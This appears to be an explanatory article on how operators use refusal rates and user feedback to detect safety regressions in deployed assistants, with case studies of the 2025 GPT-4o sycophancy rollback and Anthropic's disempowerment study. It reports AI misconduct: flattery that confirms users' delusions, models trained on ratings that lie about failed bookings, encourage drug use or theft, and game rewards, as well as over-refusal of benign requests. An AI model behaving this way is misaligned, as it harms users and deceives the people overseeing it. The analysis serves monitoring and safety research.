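# Refusal rates, user feedback and regenerations as signs that a deployed AI assistant has become less safe

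## What the signals are and what they are asked to show

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is a chat program in which a language model replies to what people type. Some people ask for dangerous or illegal things. Companies train their models to decline such requests, and often add separate filters that do the same. They change both frequently, and after each change the operator (the company that runs the assistant) needs to know whether the assistant has become less safe. The direct way to find out is to have someone read conversations and judge each reply, which is slow and expensive.

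With almost no extra effort, an operator can count from its logs how often the assistant refused and how many users pressed thumbs-down, asked for another try, left or filed a report. These are label-free signals, meaning that they can be measured without labels, which are judgements that a particular reply was right or wrong. Operators hope that a jump in one of these numbers will reveal a fault before anyone has read the conversations.

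### Two ways to get a refusal wrong

If every request is either harmful or harmless, and the assistant either refuses or answers, two of the four possible outcomes are errors.

| | Assistant refuses | Assistant answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Correct refusal | Under-refusal |
| **Harmless request** | Over-refusal | Correct answer |

Over-refusal means refusing a request that the assistant should have answered. For example, an assistant might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a frozen process because the request contains the word "kill". Anthropic's June 2026 report on the models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 defines over-refusal as "refusing to respond to benign prompts". *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) applies the term based on the task alone, even if the text involved is unpleasant. Under this definition, an assistant that refuses to translate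 a hateful letter is over-refusing if the translation is a benign task.

Under-refusal is the opposite error, answering a request the assistant should have refused, such as one for working instructions to poison somebody. Laboratories test for the two errors separately, on requests they have labelled in advance, because a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other. Anthropic found very low rates of over-refusal in that same June report, but also some regressions in the model's responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm.

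### What an operator can count

The refusal rate is the share of conversations or responses in which the assistant declines the request. Operators can measure it across all traffic without relying on users to click anything, but some refusals are easy to miss. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude, when a classifier (a separate program that screens the exchange) stops a reply, the log records the stop reason "refusal". When the model itself declines, the log contains an ordinary text reply without that stop reason. An operator who counts only these stop reasons therefore misses the model's own refusals, and one who watches only error rates misses both kinds, because the system delivers a refusal as a successful response.

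To find refusals in ordinary text, the operator searches for stock phrases or has a second language model classify the replies. The second model judges only whether a reply is a refusal, not whether refusing was right, so the count remains label-free. However, the count depends on the instructions given to that model. The judge in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* counts a reply as a refusal even if it merely offers alternatives without answering the question. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses one judge to detect direct refusals, with phrases such as "I'm not allowed to answer that question", and also uses a five-step severity scale from a full answer, through partial refusal, to a reply that shuts the conversation down. If an update made an assistant deflect politely where it used to refuse directly, its refusal rate could fall when only direct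 refusals are counted, yet stay the same under the broader definition.

A worse problem with a phrase search is that it counts a reply as a refusal if it begins "I can't help with that" and then helps. The grading rules in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) treat such a reply as harmful assistance, whatever refusal phrases it contains. The number of refusals also depends on whether responses or conversations are counted. A user who sends the same request three times in one conversation and gets three refusals adds three to a count of responses but one to a count of conversations.

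Thumbs ratings are explicit feedback, meaning a rating or report that a user gives on purpose. The user presses a button under a reply, and the operator stores the rating with the conversation. The positivity rate is the share of rated conversations that got a thumbs-up. In Cloudscape's *Generative AI feedback*, a set of design guidelines from Amazon Web Services, users rate only whether the response was helpful, and a box for reasons opens after a thumbs-down. Under this design, someone who wanted malware and got it can truthfully press thumbs-up without being asked for a reason.

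Only 1–3% of users press either button, according to *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026). *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of Claude conversations, cautions that people who rate replies are self-selected and that the conversations they rate may differ from typical use.

User reports are rarer and more deliberate. According to OpenAI's instructions, a ChatGPT user reports a reply by pressing thumbs-down, choosing to select an issue, and picking "Safety or Legal concern". A complaint about a dull answer starts with the same button, so only the later choices distinguish it from a safety report. On its help pages, Anthropic asks users to report both safety issues and safety mechanisms that get in their way. An operator who counts reports without sorting them would add together complaints that the assistant is too lax and complaints that it is too strict.

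The remaining signals are implicit feedback, meaning what a user's behaviour suggests about a response. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives the usual reason for wanting it, which is that asking people for their opinion can disrupt what they are doing, whereas the logs already exist. Search engines have long learned from which results people click, but a chat assistant gets hardly any clicks, so operators look at what users do after a response.

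Users can press a button to ask for a new response to the same message, which is called a regeneration or retry, and each press is logged. Dartmouth's *How do I regenerate responses to my prompts?* describes an icon of two circular arrows with the options "Try Again", "Add Details" and "More Concise". Only "Try Again" is even a weak sign that the reply failed, and a user who wants a good answer in fewer words presses the same icon.

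Abandonment means that the user sends nothing further after a response. The log contains no entry for this, so the operator has to decide how long a silence must last before it counts. Abandonment is the easiest signal to collect because every conversation ends, but that also makes it hard to interpret, since people leave both when they have given up and when they have what they came for.

### Why labels are scarce

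The most obvious obstacle to reviewing conversations by hand is their volume. ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion prompts a day in July 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google should be worried*. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each prompt and its reply would need about 83 hours to read one millionth of one day's traffic. The number of users has grown since then. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, CTV News reported, and by November ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

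Privacy rules limit which conversations reviewers may read. By default, Anthropic's employees cannot read a consumer's conversations unless the user has shared them as feedback or the company needs to review them to enforce its usage policy. When a user rates a response with a thumbs up or down, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years, unlinks it from the user's identity before using it, and does not combine it with that person's other chats. OpenAI may train on a whole conversation once its user has rated a response, even if the user has opted out of training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Mistral AI's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* tells users that filing a report gives the company the right to access their prompts and the responses.

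The conversations that staff can most easily read and label are those that users rated or reported, or that the company's systems flagged. These exclude unsafe answers that pleased the user and that the filters missed, which makes safety harder to measure.

Labelling is also expensive. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) collected practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology through three workshops and a review of 87 papers. Their paper, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, lists missing labels among the barriers: after release, labels often arrive late, cost a lot or never come. Participants also complained that keeping people in the loop is expensive and that qualified experts are hard to hire. Language models can do much of the labelling, but someone still has to check their judgements against a trusted set of answers, and participants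 said that such sets were lacking too.

The last difficulty is that careful people disagree about what an assistant should refuse, and more money would not settle that. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* started from 390 requests in SORRY-Bench, a public collection for testing refusals, and classified 296 of them as clearly harmful. Of the other 94, almost a quarter of the total, 29 were dual-use (open to good and bad purposes alike), 33 were against policy without being clearly harmful, and 32 were not harmful.

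The dual-use group is hard to label. In computer security, for example, a defender and an attacker may both ask an assistant to find the weak points in a program. In September 2026 Anthropic based its rule for Claude Fable 5.1 on the form of the program. The model may look for flaws in source code, the human-readable version that defenders usually have, but safeguards block the same search in compiled software. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to search compiled software. Refusing them counts as over-refusal if the label is based on the user's purpose, but not if it is based on the company's policy.

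### A constant refusal rate with twice the errors

Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 conversations before an update and 100,000 after it, each containing one request. In each period, 2,000 requests are harmful and 98,000 are harmless.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Harmful, answered (under-refusal) | 400 | 800 |
| Harmless, refused (over-refusal) | 400 | 800 |
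| Harmless, answered | 97,600 | 97,200 |
| **All refusals** | **2,000** | **2,000** |
| **Refusal rate** | **2.0%** | **2.0%** |

The update doubled both of the assistant's error rates without visibly changing its overall refusal rate. The assistant now answers 40% of harmful requests, up from 20%, and wrongly refuses about 0.8% of harmless ones, up from 0.4%.

A little algebra shows why. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *u* the share of harmful requests that the assistant answers, and *o* the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

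refusal rate = *h*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *h*)*o*

The operator observes the left-hand side but none of the three quantities on the right. A rise in *u* lowers the rate, and a rise in *o* raises it. The rate can also change when the model has not, because *h* depends on the user mix, meaning who uses the assistant and what they ask for.

If an update only makes the assistant stricter, the refusal rate rises. If it makes the assistant worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, the assistant refuses more harmless requests and complies with more harmful ones. These errors push the refusal rate in opposite directions, so they offset each other at least in part, although exact cancellation would be unusual. The refusal rate is therefore better at revealing a change in strictness than a decline in judgment, which is the more serious fault.

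The two errors also affect the refusal rate by very different amounts. With these numbers, one extra percentage point of over-refusal adds 980 refusals, while one extra point of under-refusal removes only 20. Even if the assistant stopped refusing harmful requests altogether, the rate would fall only from 2.0% to 0.4%, and 1,600 additional wrong refusals would cancel that drop.

Labelling a random sample of conversations would expose the problem if the sample were large enough. In a sample of 1,000, a reviewer could expect about 4 cases of each error before the update and 8 after it, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

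### What each signal should do

Users' reactions may separate the two errors even if the refusal rate cannot. A user who is wrongly refused knows that something went wrong and has reason to complain, while a user who obtains something unsafe may be pleased with it. These motives suggest which way each signal should move when one error becomes more common and everything else stays the same. These predictions are a hypothesis, which the real cases of 2025 and 2026 may support or contradict.

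| Signal | If over-refusal rises | If under-refusal rises |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Up | Down |
| Positivity rate | Down | Flat or up |
| Regenerations | Up | Flat or down |
| Abandonment | Up | Unclear |
| User reports | Up | Mostly flat |

The guess about abandonment is the weakest. A refused user may leave or may rephrase and try again, and a user who gets a dangerous answer may leave to use it or stay to ask follow-up questions. Some unsafe answers may also be reported, because not everyone who receives one wanted it. A parent who reads a child's chat, or a user frightened by a reply, has good reason to report it.

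If the table is roughly right, user feedback can reveal over-refusal but is nearly useless for detecting under-refusal. At worst it misleads, because a rising positivity rate looks like an improvement.

An assistant can also become less safe without any change in what it refuses. Rao and colleagues list sycophancy, where a model's replies match the user's beliefs rather than the truth, among the behaviours that practitioners want to monitor. Suppose a man wrongly believes that his neighbours are poisoning him, and the assistant tells him he is right to trust his instincts. It was appropriate to answer him, so the reply is neither an over-refusal nor an under-refusal, and he may well press thumbs-up.

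## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: users approved of a worse model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in a way that made it flatter users, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI had released it largely because people who tried it beforehand liked it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

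### How OpenAI reviewed the update

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024. For each one, engineers tested many small training changes separately, combined them into a single model and ran four kinds of checks on it.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Prepared test questions on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
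| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers about suicide and health | Among the highest-scoring candidates |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some said it felt slightly off |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users liked it |

In an A/B test, the operator gives some users the new version, leaves others on the old one and compares the two groups. If the operator assigns users at random, the two groups have a similar mix of users, so a large difference between them probably comes from the model. Several candidate versions reached A/B testing, and one that employees called HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

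None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, and some of the company's researchers were working on related problems, but the launch process didn't include a test for it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they were mostly designed to catch people trying to do harm, and users who enjoy flattery usually have no such intent.

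Only the expert testers noticed anything wrong, and accounts differ on how clearly they said so. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result, but OpenAI would still have had a more specific warning than its account suggests.

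The model had scored well and users liked it, but a few experts felt that something was wrong with it. OpenAI launched it anyway, and a week later admitted that this had been the wrong decision.

### From launch to rollback

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. Staff spent the next two days watching early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. By Sunday 27 April they had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April they started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would be finished for paying users later that day, Fortune reported.

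OpenAI is vague about which signal revealed the fault. It gives no figures for the two days of monitoring, so outsiders cannot tell whether thumbs-down ratings rose, usage changed or staff simply read the complaints on social media. ChatGPT's most vocal users objected right away, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Complaints have helped to expose faults in Claude too, but those about the GPT-4o update came only after the whole user base had it.

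The test group liked a model that the public mocked, perhaps because flattery pleases people at first but annoys them when repeated, or perhaps because the people who complained were not typical users. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, favours the first explanation. It says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

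An earlier warning had come in March, when Altman and other company leaders received a series of emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Because the emails were praise, an operator who looked only for complaints would have missed them. OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not yet check conversations for signs of psychological distress.

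OpenAI rolled back to GG, a version from late March, because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. But GG was also sycophantic. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too flattering, and GG was one of them. A/B tests can miss this problem because they compare a candidate with the model already running. If the current model flatters people, a candidate that flatters them just as much will look normal.

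### Feedback as a training reward and as a launch test

OpenAI used its users' reactions both to train the model and to decide whether to release it. In reinforcement learning, the final stage of training, the model writes replies, the developer's system scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

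The company offers this explanation tentatively, and it published no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings. The system prompt is another possible cause. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the update had launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Changing the prompt on Sunday night reduced much of the harm, but this doesn't prove that the original prompt was the cause, because new instructions can also suppress a habit that came from training. User feedback probably helped cause the sycophancy, and OpenAI confirms that it helped get the model released.

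In a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Simon Willison was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used thumbs ratings in this way before. But OpenAI had already been training GPT-4o on similar feedback. Schechner and colleagues reported in the Wall Street Journal in December 2025 that ChatGPT showed users pairs of replies millions of times a day, and that engineers trained the model on the users' choices. Early versions trained heavily on such signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people vote between two models' answers. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

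By the time OpenAI ran its A/B tests, it had trained the model on thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices, two of the things those tests measured. A metric that has been a training target is a poor independent check, because a rise in it mainly confirms that the training worked. Suppose that worse advice lowers the positivity rate by 1 percentage point and added flattery raises it by 3. The rate then rises by 2 points despite the worse advice. Training on ratings favours whatever raises them, and flattery may be easier to learn than good judgement. Without that training, candidates would differ in flattery mostly by accident, and a better rating would more often mean better advice.

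The A/B test still had some value because it showed that real people liked the model in new conversations. It would also have caught an update that annoyed users from the start, but it could not reveal a fault that they enjoyed.

### Experiments on training models to please

Researchers knew about the danger before 2025. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) traced sycophancy partly to the human judgements used in training, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that confirms their mistake to one that corrects it. Stronger training on those preferences increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others.

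In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asked for help booking a trip, the booking tool failed, and the user tended to react badly when told about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because they rewarded encouragement.

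The most worrying result for anyone who monitors averages came from a version of the second setting in which only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from details about their character and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. It scored no worse than before training on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When the researchers used another model to filter out harmful examples in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying but started talking users out of booking. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what such training can produce but gives little evidence of how often it happens with real people.

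In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the heart emoji that users can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. They trained a separate model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward in training, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

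| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The goodbyes are an example of a model exploiting its reward. Users often gave a heart as they ended a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the user didn't want to leave. Safety scores also fell somewhat for both versions trained on hearts. Hearts are rare even after the 28% increase, which took them from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,280.

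The prediction model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of its training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. Without such a reward, an operator would be training the assistant to refuse too little.

Meta's researchers also proposed using the predictions to decide which models to release. Across ten earlier models, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. But none of those models had been trained directly to win hearts, so the figure does not show how accurate the predictions would be for models trained to score well on them. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the score predicts hearts. Han and colleagues accept this limit and recommend separate checks on helpfulness, factual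 accuracy and safety, because their score mainly captures a positive tone.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised the chance of a wrong answer by about 7.6 percentage points on the original questions, and by about 11 points when the user also stated a belief. Operators who train for a pleasant personality should therefore check accuracy separately, even if they don't use thumbs ratings.

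### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (making things up), deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, run an early trial phase for volunteers.

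There is good evidence that OpenAI's testing improved after April. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores for replies to a fixed set of messages, which fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. OpenAI also checked a random sample of replies from early A/B tests and found that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In April, its A/B tests had recorded only whether people liked the model.

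But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, warns that such training may teach models to flatter people in less noticeable ways. The system card does not say whether the evaluations and the training used different scoring methods. If they used the same one, the reported improvement is weaker evidence that GPT-5 is less sycophantic.

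In October 2025, OpenAI added evaluations for related harms, covering emotional reliance and mental health, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. In August 2026, with an update to GPT-5.6, it was still running the mental health tests and published its first dedicated tests for users under 18.

Psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5, the safer model, was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but many users called it cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. Altman followed with a memo calling for "better use of user signals". According to Schechner and colleagues, he thought the company had dealt with the worst effects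 of training on such signals, and OpenAI said it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence.

It is harder to establish whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches. The Journal reported that in December 2025 executives overruled employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, but it did not mention sycophancy or safety as the reason. In another case, a faulty reward signal for ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality favoured metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that employees noticed the habit as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 and added an instruction to the prompt to restrain it. Hands-on testing caught this fault, but it was mostly harmless,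 so OpenAI had little reason to stop a release.

There seems to be no public example of OpenAI blocking a launch in the situation it faced in April 2025, when testers were uneasy about a model that users liked. Its reason for pausing parts of its work on the Astra model in August 2026 was concern about cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The lack of a public example is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, because a company that fixes a model before release has no need to announce it.

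## Claude's thumbs ratings, 2024 to 2025: approval of harmful conversations

Anthropic has published user ratings for Claude, whereas OpenAI did not publish those for its flattering version of GPT-4o. *Who's in Charge?*, a January 2026 study led by Anthropic researcher Mrinank Sharma, compared the thumbs ratings of more than 500,000 conversations with a classifier's estimate of how much each one might have harmed the user. Conversations with more potential for harm had a higher positivity rate than average. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, while Claude's overall positivity rate rose.

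### What the classifier looked for

The team defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes a user's beliefs about reality less accurate, leads them to value judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their values. Transcripts seldom show what a user truly values or what they did next, so the team rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe.

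| Potential for | Moderate | Severe | Severe cases in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates questionable beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks Claude to rule on right and wrong | The user leaves moral judgement to Claude altogether | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user regularly hands over significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

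The frequencies in Anthropic's summary of the study come from about 1.5 million conversations on its consumer service, Claude.ai, between 12 and 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as routine coding, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the remaining 110,000 or so. In a separate check, the first step wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model would have graded moderate or severe, so the true rates are probably a little higher. Researchers studied the December conversations through Clio (since renamed Anthropic Insights), a tool that shows staff only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

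The small model also discarded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, because the researchers did not think Claude should empower such people. The study therefore cannot show how users rate an assistant that helps them make malware or poison, the clearest kind of under-refusal. Most of the conversations it flags resemble the case of the man who wrongly believes that his neighbours are poisoning him, in that Claude was right to answer but answered badly. In one group of severe cases, very like his, users described stalking and surveillance by relatives, colleagues or governments, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN".

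### Flagged conversations had better ratings

To look back over a year, the team used rated conversations, which Anthropic keeps longer than others. It sampled 563,612 of them from October 2024 to November 2025, about 43,000 for each full month, and graded them in the same way. Users had given a thumbs-up to 79.8% of the sample. The rate was higher among conversations flagged as moderate or severe, for all three kinds of distortion. The paper's text gives only the direction of these differences, but none can be larger than about 20 percentage points because the baseline is already so high.

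The pattern was consistent across topics, so it is not only because people rate personal conversations more generously than coding ones. The researchers infer from the ratings that users either do not notice this behaviour or do not mind it.

That is a reasonable inference, but parts of the method would raise the positivity rate of flagged conversations above the baseline even if users had no preference for bad advice. For one, the baseline pools the whole period, and Claude's positivity rate rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. Flagged conversations became more common over the same months, so a disproportionate share came from when ratings were higher overall. No month's rate exceeded 83.7%, so this difference in timing can explain a gap of at most 4 points.

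The grading rules create a bias that is harder to quantify. Under these rules, the classifier considers whether the user pushed back, and severe reality distortion is described partly by the user's failure to object. Suppose Claude assures two people that their phones are bugged, and only one protests. The protester's conversation is more likely to get a milder grade, and also more likely to get a thumbs-down. The flagged group will therefore contain too many contented users because of how the researchers defined it.

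Both problems weaken the claim that users prefer these conversations, but they matter much less to an operator who only wants to find the conversations. If flagged conversations have an above-average positivity rate, they must be rarer among thumbs-down conversations than among all rated conversations. Whatever the reason for the pattern, an operator would find fewer of them by reading thumbs-down conversations than by reading the same number of rated conversations picked at random.

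The ratings are also self-selected, and Anthropic expects people to rate most often when a conversation was notably good or notably bad. For example, 1,000 users might receive bad personal advice, with half of them pleased and half displeased. If 4% of the pleased users press a button but only 1% of the displeased ones do, the operator sees 20 thumbs-up and 5 thumbs-down, a positivity rate of 80%. This imbalance would distort the comparison between flagged and ordinary conversations only if it were larger for the flagged ones. It could be, since someone ashamed of having taken bad advice has a good reason to leave without rating the conversation.

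The classifier also makes mistakes. To check it, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 judgements. Claude Opus 4.5 matched 74% of them exactly and came within one level on 96%. A one-level error between mild and moderate changes whether a conversation counts as flagged. Random errors would mix ordinary conversations into the flagged group and pull its positivity rate towards the baseline, so they are unlikely to have created the gap.

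### What users would have thought of a different answer

The classifier graded the whole conversation up to the reply that the user rated, so a thumbs-up may not be for the harmful part. Someone might spend an hour having their suspicions confirmed, then ask for a recipe and give that reply a thumbs-up. The ratings also don't show how the same person would have reacted to a more careful answer, and a company would need to know that before concluding that bad advice wins approval.

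The researchers came closer to that comparison by testing a preference model, which predicts which of several replies people would favour. Its scores are used in training, much as those from Meta's predictor of hearts were. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to draw disempowering replies from Claude, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets of these replies. The share of disempowering replies among those selected hardly changed as the sets grew, whereas it should have risen if the model tended to score such replies higher.

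So the preference model did not strongly favour such replies, but it did not discourage them either. It is a poor stand-in for real users, because Anthropic had trained it to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones. But the result suggests that training on such a preference model is less risky than training directly on thumbs ratings, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

One of the test conversations also makes it doubtful that everything the study counts as harmful is harmful. A user who has a deadline and a pile of laundry, and who hasn't eaten by one in the afternoon, asks the assistant to "just decide" what to do. One reply orders the user to go and eat, then work for 45 minutes. The other gives nearly the same advice but leaves the decision to the user. The preference model scored the first reply higher, while the researchers classed that reply as supporting disempowerment.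 Many people would also prefer the first reply. The study flags conversations for their potential to disempower users, so some of them, especially at the moderate level, may have done no harm. Some of the thumbs-up that flagged conversations received were probably deserved, though that is much harder to say of the ones from users whose delusions Claude confirmed.

### Ratings fell when users regretted what they had done

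The team also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, which it calls actualised disempowerment. The results differed among the three kinds of distortion.

| What the user appeared to have done | Typical sign | Positivity rate against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted a false belief | "you've opened my eyes" | Higher |
| Adopted a value judgement that was not their own | Regret | Much lower |
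| Acted on Claude's advice or sent its script | "it wasn't me" | Much lower |

The obvious explanation is that some users had learned that relying on Claude was a mistake and others had not. A man who sends his ex-girlfriend a message that Claude wrote may regret it within minutes. If he returns to the conversation to say so, he is unlikely to press thumbs-up. A man who now believes that the police are following him has not learned that he is mistaken. Some users in this position ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and most continued to believe what Claude had told them. Their ratings are the study's clearest example of users approving of harmful conversations.

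However, the contrast is partly circular, because the researchers identified harmful actions largely by looking for regret, and people who regret a conversation naturally rate it badly. Anyone who sent a message Claude wrote and was pleased with the result would not have shown regret. Similarly, "you've opened my eyes" is a sign of a new belief but also a compliment. The result for value judgements is the weakest of the three, because the researchers found no confirmed example to check that classifier against, and it detected no cases in the 1.5 million conversations from December.

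Even if regretful users reliably pressed thumbs-down, they would be too few to noticeably change the average rating. The classifier found actualised action distortion in 0.018% of the December conversations. The real number is probably higher, because many people who regret following Claude's advice never return to the conversation to say so, and an operator can't count on them to leave a rating either.

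### Why flagged conversations became more common

The share of flagged conversations in the ratings data rose through the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The positivity rate improved by 8 points over the same year, so anyone watching it would probably have concluded that Claude was getting better.

Claude may well have been getting better at most things. The flagged conversations can account for only a small part of the rise in the positivity rate. Even if their share had gone from zero to 10%, and all of them had earned a thumbs-up, the rate would have risen from 75.7% to only about 78.1%. A problem of this size is easy to miss in an average that is rising for other reasons.

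The rise in flagged conversations could come from a change in the mix of users rather than in Claude's behavior. In the December traffic, the classifier flagged about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle as moderate or severe, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Suppose it flags 8% of relationship conversations and 1% of everything else, and relationship conversations grow from 10% to 20% of all ratings. The overall flagged share then rises from 1.7% to 2.4%, even though Claude behaves as it did before.

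Looking at one topic at a time tests for this. In the invented example, the rate within relationship conversations would still be 8%. The researchers checked the six topics with the highest rates. All six had grown as a share of the ratings, while software development had shrunk, so a change in topics did contribute to the trend. But the flagged share also rose within the high-risk topics, so the change in topics cannot be the whole explanation.

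Even within a single topic, the flagged share could rise without any change in Claude if users brought more serious problems. For example, relationship conversations include some about a birthday present and others about a violent partner, and the flagged share would rise if the second kind became more common. There is some evidence of such a shift. The classifier also recorded signs that users were vulnerable, for example because of a bereavement or a mental health crisis, and these increased markedly. By November 2025, about 4% of rated conversations showed moderate vulnerability.

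The researchers doubt that people's lives became much harder in a single year. They think it more likely that users grew more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or that more vulnerable people began to rate their conversations. The data don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters to an operator, because if users became more open, Claude had already been talking to vulnerable people without knowing it.

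Better models could also produce the trend by giving people less to complain about. If Claude writes working code more often, fewer programmers press thumbs-down, and all other ratings make up a larger share of the total. The within-topic check removes some of this effect, since many of the missing complaints would have been about software, but better models also give fewer useless answers about health or money.

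A rough calculation suggests that this effect is real but small. Suppose the number of thumbs-up stayed constant and a fall in complaints caused the whole rise in positivity from 75.7% to 83.7%. For every 100 ratings in October 2024, there would be about 90 a year later, and the share of any other kind of conversation would grow by about 11%. A flagged share of 4% would become roughly 4.4%. A sharp increase would need another cause, unless the people giving thumbs-up had also changed. Because the study drew nearly the same number of conversations for each full month, it shows shares but not whether flagged conversations became more numerous or other ratings became fewer.

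### Whether a new model was to blame

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, shortly before the sharpest part of the rise. The researchers do not attribute the rise to these models. They argue that a fault in a new model should make the flagged share jump when users switch to it, whereas the share climbed gradually over several months. A release can also change who uses Claude, what they ask for and which users give ratings.

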